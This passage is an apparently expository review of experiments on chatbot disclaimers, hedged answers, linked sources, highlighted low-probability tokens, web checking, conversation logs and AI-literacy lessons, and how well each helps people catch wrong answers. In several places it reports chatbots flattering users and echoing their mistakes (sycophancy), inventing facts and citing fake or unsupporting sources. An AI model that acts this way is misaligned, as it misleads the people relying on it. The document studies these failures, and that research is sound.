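The most encouraging result comes from an early experiment, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). In January 2024, 419 people saw 18 questions with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained a small fabrication and six a large one. A small fabrication might change a colour from white to pale violet, and a large one might change it to neon green. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

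The warning lowered belief in false answers only. People who saw it recognised 32% of the small fabrications, compared with 25% without it, and 57% of the large ones, compared with 48%. Their average rating of the true answers barely changed, from 3.98 to 4.00 on a five-point scale. The warning seems to have improved people's judgement and not just made them more doubtful, but it did not make them less willing to like or share false answers.

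Applying these figures to current chatbots is risky. Nahar and colleagues got the model to invent falsehoods by presenting the task as a game, and these may be easier to notice than errors that arise without such a prompt. Participants also had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which few people do when they ask a chatbot for help. The experiment therefore shows that a warning can help people who are already looking for errors, but it cannot show whether a warning makes people start looking.

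Later experiments on belief have been less favourable. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in all. In the first, participants read a deliberately one-sided article, produced with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can be wrong because they learn from human data, which may be biased, and because they cannot tell accurate statements from inaccurate ones as they write. Others saw ChatGPT's own short disclaimer after the article.

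The passage lowered general trust in AI, as Zhou and colleagues' cards did, but it did not significantly reduce the AI-written article's influence on what people believed afterwards. The short disclaimer changed neither.

This may be because readers were judging the argument and giving little weight to who had made it, in which case a lower opinion of the source would hardly matter. The article was about as persuasive when the researchers attributed it to a human author. In the second experiment, Spearing and colleagues also corrected the misleading claims after people had read them. This reduced the article's influence, but eliminated it only when people had also read the passage beforehand. However, a correction requires someone who knows which claims are wrong, and a person alone with a chatbot usually has no one who does.

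The experiment included no accurate article on the same subject, so it cannot show whether the passage would also have made people reject true statements. In addition, it concerned persuasion by a one-sided case for an economic policy, which is quite different from a wrong date or an invented reference that a suspicious reader could look up.

An experiment in Germany tested the opposite case, in which everything the chatbot wrote was correct. In October 2023, researchers showed 508 adults a conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers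 had set in advance as meaningful. People's ratings were far more closely related to their existing attitude to chatbots than to whether they had read the disclaimer.

Many participants may have missed the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about what they had been told about the chatbot's sources. But excluding those who failed did not change the result. The disclaimer did not make people reject correct information, which is a point in its favor. Whether it would have helped them against false information is unknown.

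### Intending to check and checking

Few of these experiments gave people a chance to check anything. *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer. Its 200 participants, Chinese adults aged 60 and over, saw screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a service or travel decision and one about sleep and tiredness. Half of them also saw a short panel under each answer, warning that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for their circumstances and recommending that they check authoritative sources or ask a professional. The same half saw labels such as "authoritative source A", which did not refer to any real source.

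On a seven-point scale, the intention to verify was 4.72 with the panel and labels and 4.41 without them. The intention to follow the advice hardly differed, at 4.97 with them and 5.03 without. These results are compatible, because people may check an answer and then act on it. The result fits the idea that a warning works better when it names something to do, although the panel named only broad kinds of source. Yu and colleagues tested the panel and labels together, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

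After the questions about each answer, participants could open a small box marked as source information. Of those who had seen the additions, 42% opened it at least once, compared with 27% of the others. One group had about twice as many college graduates as the other, and after adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap could still plausibly be due to chance (p = .07). The box contained only a brief neutral text, so opening it was a sign of curiosity but did little to check the answer. All of the answers were cautious and free of errors, so the experiment could not measure whether participants would have caught an error.

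The wider field has the same gap. Blanchard and colleagues classify 18 studies in their review. All 18 examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined skepticism, but none examined both skepticism and verification.

People who accept the same wrong answers with a warning as without it may have overlooked the warning, or they may have checked the answers and missed the errors. An experiment that records only the final answer does not show which happened, so designers learn little from it about what to change. A larger typeface, for example, might help people who overlooked the warning, but not people who checked and missed the errors.

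The missing measurements also make it easy to claim too much. Blanchard and colleagues describe Bo and colleagues' experiment with logic questions and jars as the most direct evidence that "warnings change awareness more readily than behavior". But the experiment's closest measure of awareness was a question at the end about how accurate the advice had seemed. The reminder did not significantly lower those ratings, though it did change behaviour somewhat on the logic questions. The experiment by Spearing and colleagues supports that claim better, since it measured a general attitude and the influence of a particular article separately, and only the attitude changed.

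Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in warnings that identify where a system tends to fail. They cite a 2023 experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three domains. These descriptions are harder to keep accurate than a general notice, because someone has to find out where the current model fails and revise them when the model changes. It is also unclear whether people scrutinise an answer more because of its subject, such as medicine, since none of the studies in the review compared a risky subject with a safer one in the same experiment.

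### The case for keeping disclaimers

Even a weak warning can be worth including if it takes almost no effort. Bo, Kumar and colleagues recommend disclaimers for this reason, as a way to reduce overreliance. In the experiment with logic questions and jars, the reminder added little to the time people spent on the advice, whereas the more elaborate designs slowed them down noticeably. An effect too small for an experiment with a few hundred people to detect could still prevent many errors among the more than a billion people who use AI.

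There is also little evidence that warnings do harm. Nahar and colleagues found no drop in belief in true answers, and the German disclaimer barely changed how credible people found correct information. The main sign of harm is from the jar experiment, where people used good advice somewhat less after a reminder, but that difference may be due to chance.

Disclaimers may matter most to people who know least about chatbots. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the participants who understood language models worst trusted them most, even when they could see the usual notice. A newcomer who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database has more to learn from a warning than a medical student who already discounts its advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson expect disclaimers to work best for new users and when use is brief or occasional, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears every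 time. They suggest varying the wording, or showing a disclaimer only where errors are especially likely. None of the experiments described here followed people over weeks of use, so it is unknown how quickly a warning loses its effect.

The experiments may also understate the effect of existing disclaimers. Many participants had used ChatGPT or a similar product and had probably seen its notice many times, so the groups without a warning already knew something about the risk. The experiments therefore tested whether repeating a notice helps. To learn what would happen if companies removed their notices altogether, researchers would need people who had never seen one, and such people are now hard to find.

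A stronger objection concerns who ends up responsible for errors. Some students in the database course did not want to check the tutor's answers. They asked for citations or a guarantee from the professor, and one wanted any mistakes that came from the tutor to count against the tutor rather than the student. Blanchard and colleagues add that a company may post a disclaimer while advertising its system as reliable, which encourages people to treat its answers as already checked. They also doubt that a disclaimer gives a company much legal protection. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

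## Signals attached to particular answers, in experiments and real conversations

Besides a general warning, a chatbot can attach a signal to a particular answer, such as a phrase of doubt, a link to a source or a coloured mark on an uncertain figure. Like the flags in the earlier example of 100 answers, these signals can direct people's checks to where errors are most likely. This works only if the signals appear more often beside wrong answers than right ones and people act on them.

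### Answers that express doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. While 114 of the people had no AI, the others saw answers that were attributed to a fictional search engine but taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw them without hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for a third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but". Everyone could search the web or use any other source.

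People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI on 74.8% of questions, compared with 80.9% for those who saw no hedges. They also answered more questions correctly (72.8% compared with 63.9%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. People without AI got 74.2% right, so even with hedges, using an AI that was wrong half the time did not improve accuracy overall.

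An exploratory analysis separated the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| What people saw | Correct where the AI was right | Correct where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
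| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. In the first-person group, people rejected hedged answers somewhat more often, whether right or wrong, and d′ was about 1.3 for both hedged and unhedged answers. In the group that never saw a hedge, it was only about 0.8. The first-person hedges therefore seem to have worked mainly as a general warning, which made people more careful with everything the AI produced.

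Hedges that contained no information could still improve accuracy because people were free to look elsewhere. The first-person group reported searching the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. But having an AI answer affected how often people searched much more than its wording did. People without AI searched the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw only unhedged answers.

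Random hedges from a more accurate chatbot could do more harm than good. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered the share of correct answers by 3 points where the AI was right and raised it by about 8 points where it was wrong. At those rates, if a chatbot were right on 90 of 100 questions and hedged every answer, its users would lose about 2.7 correct answers on the questions it got right and gain about 0.8 on those it got wrong. If it hedged only half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, they would lose about 0.3 and gain about 0.4. Current chatbots may hedge less than half of their wrong answers, since fewer than one in five of the wrong answers in Google's test of easy questions included any expression of doubt.

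Companies may also hesitate to make their chatbots hedge often. The first-person phrases lowered how much people wanted to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, although they hardly changed how trustworthy people found it.

### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually support their answers with reasons, and increasingly with links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of support on 308 US adults. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of its answers were a single sentence, and others came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not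 to search elsewhere.

| Form of Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 67% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, right or wrong. Sources alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People often accepted wrong answers throughout, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided. When Theta gave only a sentence, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.3. With sources alone, d′ rose to about 0.15, so people could still barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

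An explanation is weak evidence for an answer if the same model wrote both. To get explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, and it wrote a fluent paragraph for wrong answers as well as right ones. Without links, participants rated the justification 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong. Explanations also seem to have satisfied people's curiosity. After a right answer without links, 71% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was one.

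A source is usually written by someone other than the chatbot, so it can contradict the chatbot's answer. In their comments, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the linked pages.

Explanations did reduce overreliance in the maze experiment described earlier, but there people could use the explanation to check the answer. A reader without outside help can check a paragraph about Brazil only by looking for contradictions.

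Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three explanations were contradictory, so the difference may have other causes.

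Most participants (189 of 308) also never opened a link, while 45 opened one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people gave the correct answer in 37% of cases where they opened a link, 24% where they had links but didn't open any, and 20% where they had no links. So people who checked still usually missed the error, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

People opened a link in a quarter of cases. Those cases accounted for slightly more than half of the benefit of sources, assuming that the people who opened links would otherwise have done as well as everyone else. The rest may have come from reading the web addresses or thinking for longer.

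The low rate of clicking does not prove that people had stopped evaluating answers, because someone who opens a link still has to read the page. People spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a link and about one minute when they did not. The study paid them the same amount however well they did, so skipping the links to save time would have been reasonable.

People may check even less when nobody is studying them closely. In a preliminary study, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Self-reports are also unreliable. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants reported reading the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but the software recorded clicks for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source.

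Sources alone protected people best against wrong answers, but they might not be the best design for an accurate chatbot. If Theta had been right on 90 of 100 such questions and the rates had stayed the same, people would have answered about 69 correctly with sources alone, 72 with explanations alone and 74 with both. Chatbots sometimes cite sources that are fake or don't support the answer, and the experiment did not test these. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, so a bad source could mislead people who don't open it.

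### Highlighting doubtful words

Software can colour the tokens that a language model gave a low probability. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* with people choosing delivery vehicles. In each task, participants used a search tool built on a language model to find which of two cars had more cargo space for its length.

A first experiment, with 90 people and no colours, showed the need for some signal. In the last task, the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car, apparently because it mixed up the figures for folded and upright seats. Only 47% of the people using the tool chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine. Nobody who received a wrong figure asked about it again. Yet the two groups rated their results about equally reliable.

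The second experiment had 120 participants and used OpenAI's GPT-3, an older model whose token probabilities were available. One group saw plain answers. Another saw figures in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the remaining figures in green. In the error-prone last task, 26% of people chose correctly with plain answers, 53% with red marks, and 58% with red and green.

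The colours worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among those who saw colours and began by asking for a direct comparison of the two cars, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question in the second task, where the figures were mostly right, and 15 of 31 did so in the last task. Of the 19 people who asked for the same comparison but saw no colours, only two followed it up in either task. Ratings of the tool's reliability did not fall significantly, so people can check more without losing much trust in a system.

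However, the experiment made the error unusually easy to correct. The researchers gave the model the true figures for every query except the first one in the last task, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer, whereas a real chatbot may repeat its mistake. They also chose a task in which the wrong figure was likely to have a low probability, which is not true of every error.

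The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested on logic questions and jars was less successful. On the logic questions, people who saw it followed unhelpful advice less often (38% instead of 56%), but they also followed helpful advice less often (52% instead of 66%). Only the drop for unhelpful advice was statistically significant. Their ability to tell helpful from unhelpful advice (d′) was only slightly higher than the 0.3 or so with plain advice, so most of the effect seems to have been a general reluctance to follow the AI. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. A plain reminder to verify had done better on the same questions.

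The difference between the two experiments may depend on what the colours marked. In the car task, the doubtful token was often the figure that decided the answer, and people could ask about it again. In a written argument, a low probability may mean only that several words would have fitted equally well, and a faulty inference can consist entirely of predictable words. Participants in the logic experiment also had no outside source to consult if the colours made them doubt the advice.

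Descriptions of where a system tends to fail, such as those that helped people in the 2023 experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, don't depend on the model's probabilities, so they can cover errors to which the model gives a high probability. They fall between a general warning and a signal about one answer, because they separate risky kinds of question from safer ones but cannot identify the wrong answers within each kind. The user must also recognise which kind of question she is asking.

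### Web search beside the chatbot

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, May 2026) reports an experiment that made it easy to check a chatbot's answers against outside sources. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Three of the six answers each person received were wrong. The answers included links, and a button below the chatbot opened a Google search for the question. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

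People accepted wrong answers even when they had a search engine. Those who reported more trust in chatbots agreed with the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong. They did better than others when it was right and worse when it was wrong, which left them no better or worse overall.

Checking seemed to be a habit more than a response to particular answers. Of the 199 people, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for every question, and 63 visited none at all. People were no more likely to visit one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to visit one when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this judgement was unreliable, since it led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

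Of the characteristics measured, trust was the strongest predictor of outside checking, and more trusting participants visited fewer websites. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so some may have reported less trust because they had looked up an answer and found it wrong. It is therefore unclear how much low trust caused the checking. Participants with similar trust also differed widely in how much they checked.

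Only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited were reached through the chatbot's own links, perhaps because the search button was convenient or because people wanted a source that the chatbot had not chosen.

More searching did not clearly help either. The number of ordinary websites that people visited had no detectable relation to their accuracy, possibly because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. For example, they counted Colombia as the South American country with the most plant species after Brazil, but a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela above it. A person who looked up a wrong answer to such a question could find a page that confirmed it.

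People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but the advantage was clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, consulting another AI tool made no detectable difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other tools as a way to check answers, but the experiment gives little evidence that a second chatbot helps people catch errors.

Participants also agreed with wrong answers significantly more often if they saw a friendly version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!", than if they saw a neutral one. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed significance, so friendliness seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general.

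The amount of checking in this experiment is probably not typical. Many people dropped out when they learned they had to install tracking software, and those who stayed knew it was recording their visits. They also had a search button in front of them, on a page about finding the correct answer.

### Checking in real conversations

Records of ordinary conversations avoid this problem because the users aren't being tested. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, November 2026) analysed two large collections of these records. The first contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly, and the second contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to make available.

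Biswas and Lin paired each of the chatbot's answers with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations. A language model then read each pair, with some of the preceding conversation, and gave the message one of four labels. "Checking" means asking for evidence, reasons or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" "Challenging" means disputing the answer, pointing out an error or proposing a correction or an alternative. "Accepting" means carrying on without doing either. The fourth label covers messages that don't respond to a checkable claim or recommendation. If a message both checked and challenged, it counted as challenging.

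Of the pairs, 368,644 qualified as responses to something checkable, and users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these. The share was 30.3% in the publicly shared conversations and 25.2% in the other collection.

The labels seem fairly accurate in the limited testing done so far. One person reviewed 200 messages the model had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. Nobody measured how many such messages the model missed. The 28.7% may also include some users who did not suspect an error, since someone who proposes an alternative may simply prefer it.

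This visible scrutiny was concentrated in some conversations. Biswas and Lin ranked the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges by how often the user checked or challenged. In each conversation in the top tenth, users did so in at least 71% of exchanges. This group included 14% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5% of those that began with a writing task.

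A user who had just questioned an answer was about 25 percentage points more likely than others to question the next one. Most of this gap reflects differences between conversations, and only a small part seems to come from questioning one answer making users more likely to question the next. The pattern resembles the split between habitual checkers and non-checkers in the web-search experiment. But users may also object repeatedly because the chatbot keeps failing, whatever their habits.

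Users checked hedged answers slightly more often than otherwise similar unhedged ones. The relative risk ratio was 1.10, meaning that the chance of checking divided by the chance of accepting was 10% higher for hedged answers. For challenging, the ratio was 1.04. If users accepted 71, checked 12 and challenged 17 of 100 unhedged answers, they would accept about 70, check 13 and challenge 17 of 100 hedged ones.

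In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users checked more (1.08) but challenged less (0.86) when the chatbot hedged. Perhaps users have less to dispute when the chatbot has already expressed doubt, and ask how to confirm a diagnosis instead.

These are correlations, and chatbots may hedge most on subjects where users would have asked questions anyway. The analysis controlled for the opening topic, the length of the answer and the model, among other things, but not for whether the answer was right. The small association does not contradict the medical experiment, where people did more of their own web searches after a hedge, because a transcript would not record such searches.

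Other signals had stronger associations that were no easier to interpret. After answers that contained a web address, the ratios were 1.73 for checking and 1.86 for challenging. The link may have given users something to question, or users may have asked for a source because they already had doubts. Together, the signals in an answer barely predicted how the user would respond. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, they scored about 0.55, while the opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.59.

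Links were also rare, with a written web address in only 1.3% of the qualifying answers. Software that searched for appeals to authority, such as mentions of research or experts, found them in 31.9%. In a small check, about a third of those detections were mistaken. The records may also omit links that users saw. Even so, answers appealed to outside evidence far more often than they included a recorded link.

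Transcripts can make users look less careful than they are. If a user looks up an answer, finds it correct and asks the next question, this is counted as acceptance. If she finds a serious error and leaves, there is no next message, so the exchange is left out of the data. Almost 60% of participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues never wrote to the chatbot, but many of them looked up its answers elsewhere, and a transcript would show hardly any of that checking.

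Transcripts also can't show whether the scrutiny worked. Biswas and Lin did not grade the answers, so it is unknown whether users questioned wrong answers more often than right ones, or whether they ended up with a correct answer. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, but the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake.

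## Lessons and training about what chatbots get wrong

Unlike a notice, a lesson has room to explain why chatbots make mistakes, show examples, and have people practise finding errors. Explanation and practice should have different effects. Someone who learns that a chatbot works by predicting the next word may expect more errors, but she still has to work out which answers are wrong. Someone who has marked twenty chatbot answers, and learned each time whether she was right, may get better or quicker at spotting the wrong ones. In the earlier formula, explanation changes a person's estimate of p, while practice can raise d or lower c.

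### A four-minute lesson in Estonia

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a lesson that was mostly explanation. In October 2024, 36 Estonian students in their last year of school read a text about ChatGPT and then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's help. Nineteen, chosen at random, got the full lesson, which took 4.3 minutes to read on average. The other 17 got only its opening, which took about a minute and described what ChatGPT is good for.

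The full lesson explained next-word prediction and how to write a prompt. It showed screenshots of invented facts and failed reasoning, and warned that ChatGPT sounds just as confident when it is wrong. It also advised asking the same question several times, asking for the reasoning, and looking facts up elsewhere.

Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and half of these answers were wrong. Students first decided whether to use the answer. If they declined, they chose from four other options.

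| | Opening only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 56% | 49% |
| Rejected right answers | 19% | 37% |

Students who read the full lesson accepted fewer wrong answers, which could easily be due to chance, but they also rejected more right ones, which probably is not (p = .025). Going by these averages, d′, a measure of how well students told right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.7 without the full lesson and 0.4 with it. If ChatGPT had been right on 90 of 100 such puzzles, students who read the full lesson would have used about 16 fewer right answers and avoided less than one additional wrong one.

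With so few students, the true effects could be quite different. The data are compatible with a lesson that cuts acceptance of wrong answers by 27 percentage points, and with one that raises it by 13. A general aversion to ChatGPT, caused by the lesson, therefore remains a possible explanation for why students rejected more right answers. Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because students would then have rejected more wrong answers too. But the students did reject slightly more wrong answers, and the true increase may be as large as the increase for right answers.

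The procedure may also have exaggerated the harm. The study counted students as rejecting an answer even if they declined it because they wanted to try the puzzle themselves. If ChatGPT's answer was correct, they could then no longer choose it. The lesson ended by reminding students that ChatGPT is no replacement for thinking, which could well have encouraged them to decline.

Students found the puzzles hard to check. After rejecting a wrong answer, they chose the right one in 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They also had little reason to try harder, since the only reward was a raffle that every participant entered. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers, which Puppart and Aru see as a sign that fast thinking causes overreliance. But slower students also rejected more right answers, so they may simply have been more inclined to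 reject any answer.

Perhaps the lesson also told students little they didn't already know. Those who read it reported learning more than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limits. Many people already know that chatbots invent things. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants were familiar with hallucinations and 68% said they had encountered them. More than half of those who had encountered them said the main sign was poor content, which doesn't help people spot an error in an otherwise good answer.

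### A two-hour workshop in France

At a French middle school, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a workshop that included practice. Teachers explained how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. The class then discussed faults in chatbot answers. In small groups, students received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary.

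Two days later, 116 students, most of them 13 to 15 years old, each solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Of these students, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had removed important information from half of the prompts without telling the students. For example, the prompt for a problem about why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room might ask only why some objects feel cold.

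| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted complete prompts | 79% | 74% |
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 67% | 52% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 28% | 59% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Together, the middle rows suggest that students who had attended the workshop did something about an incomplete prompt roughly four times in five, compared with about half the time for the others. They were also better at judging the chatbot's answers, in that their opinion of whether an answer was correct depended more on whether the prompt had been complete.

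It is less clear whether the workshop taught students to recognise a bad prompt. Workshop students accepted somewhat fewer prompts, both complete and incomplete, and the drop was not significantly larger for incomplete ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two kinds apart, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 without the workshop, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made students act on doubts they would have had anyway. In line with this, students without the workshop who replaced a complete prompt with their own scored about four points lower on those problems than on the ones where they kept it, while workshop students scored no lower when they did this.

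The workshop changed what students did, but none of the six attitudes toward chatbots in the questionnaire, including trust, changed reliably. A school that evaluated the workshop by asking students how much they trusted ChatGPT might have concluded that it had failed.

Which classes attended the workshop depended on the timetable, so the groups may have differed in their teachers or science ability. The analysis treated students as independent of their classmates, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test.

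### Why the two lessons had different results

The French workshop lasted almost thirty times as long as the Estonian lesson, but length cannot be the whole explanation, because a few minutes of reading can sometimes help. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. That experiment used a simulated AI system, not a chatbot, so it doesn't show that a short text would work for ChatGPT.

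Students' options for acting on their doubts probably mattered more. In Estonia, the chatbot's answer was shown as a picture, so students could not ask again or request the reasoning, although the lesson had just advised both. They could only solve the puzzle themselves or reject the answer on suspicion. In France, students could rewrite the prompt or ask another question, as they had practised in the workshop. They could also reject a prompt without losing the chatbot's help.

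The errors also differed. A student can notice that a prompt leaves something out by comparing it with the problem on her desk, but to notice that ChatGPT has miscalculated which of five objects is heaviest, she more or less has to do the calculation herself. The French check took less effort and was more likely to succeed, so one would expect more of it even if both groups had learned equally much about chatbots.

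This also limits what the study can show about the workshop's effect. Clerc and colleagues note that the workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources. The test contained no deliberately false answers, and its format closely resembled the workshop exercises, although it covered different subjects. The students may therefore have become better at managing a conversation with a chatbot without getting better at catching a false statement in a complete, well-written answer.

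The results could also differ because of the students' ages, the small Estonian sample or the way the French school formed its groups. Giving the Estonian puzzles to students who had attended the French workshop would help separate these explanations. If they still accepted half of the wrong answers, the kind of error would be the more likely cause, whereas accepting far fewer would suggest that the practice was.

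### Practice at finding errors

Research on older AI systems suggests that practice does not always help. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, gave them advice and highlighted the words that had influenced its answer. Some participants first practised on eight reviews. They corrected the highlighting, said whether the advice was right, and then saw what they had missed.

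Practice made people rely on the classifier less, but it didn't make them better at judging when to rely on it. People who saw its failures early underestimated how good it was. One reason may be that half of the advice in the practice round was wrong. Trainers have to include many errors so that people can practise finding them, but this can make a system look worse than it is. Telling trainees the system's real error rate might prevent this.

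The feedback may also have been impossible to learn from. One example was that the classifier had marked "the" as a sign of a fake review when it should have counted as only a weak sign. Few people could apply such a rule to the next review. Practice seems more promising when errors look alike in recognisable ways. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that 32 professional analysts, who made 2,544 judgements in all, became better at telling real photographs from AI-generated images. Such images may share visible flaws, whereas a wrong date in a chatbot's answer looks exactly like a right one. Feedback may also help more with problems like Shaw and Nave's puzzles, which people can solve by thinking harder, than it did with the hotel reviews.

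Chiang and Yin studied both approaches before chatbots became common. In their 2021 experiment, which Puppart and Aru describe, overreliance fell significantly when people read a short warning that a model performs worse on data unlike its training data. In 2022, Chiang and Yin compared tutorials on machine learning. An interactive tutorial about the particular model in use reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task, but tutorials made no difference to people who were bad at it. The cost formula predicts this, since people who cannot recognise an error gain little from looking for one.

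Simply showing people that an AI system makes mistakes has had mixed results. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment with 249 people, tested a tutorial that did this. The tutorial helped people judge their own performance more accurately but did not improve their use of the system's advice overall. Peters and Scharlau went further and urged people to be skeptical while they sorted images with an AI system whose advice got worse over time. This did not improve performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Study published*, a summary from TRR 318, the German research centre where Peters and Scharlau work.

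### Training for adults and employees

The best-known experiment with employees dates from 2023 and used a model that is now old, OpenAI's GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group some tasks that suited GPT-4 and one that was beyond it. Some consultants also received training, which Blanchard and colleagues describe as training in prompt engineering, or writing instructions for a model. On the task beyond GPT-4's ability, consultants who used the model gave the right answer less often than those who worked without AI, and the training did not prevent this.

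This is not very surprising, because a course in writing prompts teaches people to get more out of a model and may make them more confident in its output. The result is weak evidence of how a course in finding errors would have done. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that a current one might complete the same task easily. The result shows that skilled professionals can follow a plausible wrong answer, but it is a poor guide to which tasks they should be wary of today.

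One trial suggests that training people in how to ask can improve the answers they get from a chatbot. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied people ranking items with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot's advice repeated people's own mistakes, both the advice and their final rankings got worse. Lessons in AI and prompting made the chatbot repeat people's wrong rankings less often, and its advice improved.

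But mistakes still carried over through the rest of the conversation. A general warning hardly addresses this limit. A user who reads "AI can make mistakes" may think of errors the chatbot introduces, not one she supplied three messages earlier. She may even ask the chatbot to check her work and take its agreement as confirmation.

Lessons that explain how chatbots work seem to make adults feel better informed. In December 2025, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) recruited 313 US adults and had some of them play the part of a language model in training. Those who did rated their own knowledge of AI at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the others, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. The trial mainly studied persuasion, so these ratings do not show whether anyone became better at finding mistakes.

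In one experiment, lessons about ChatGPT lowered people's intention to use it for riskier health questions but not for less risky ones. Of the participants, 191 watched a short animation, 203 saw a set of images and 205 saw neither. The intention to use ChatGPT for riskier questions averaged 3.12 out of 5 without a lesson, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. The lessons also lowered trust in ChatGPT.

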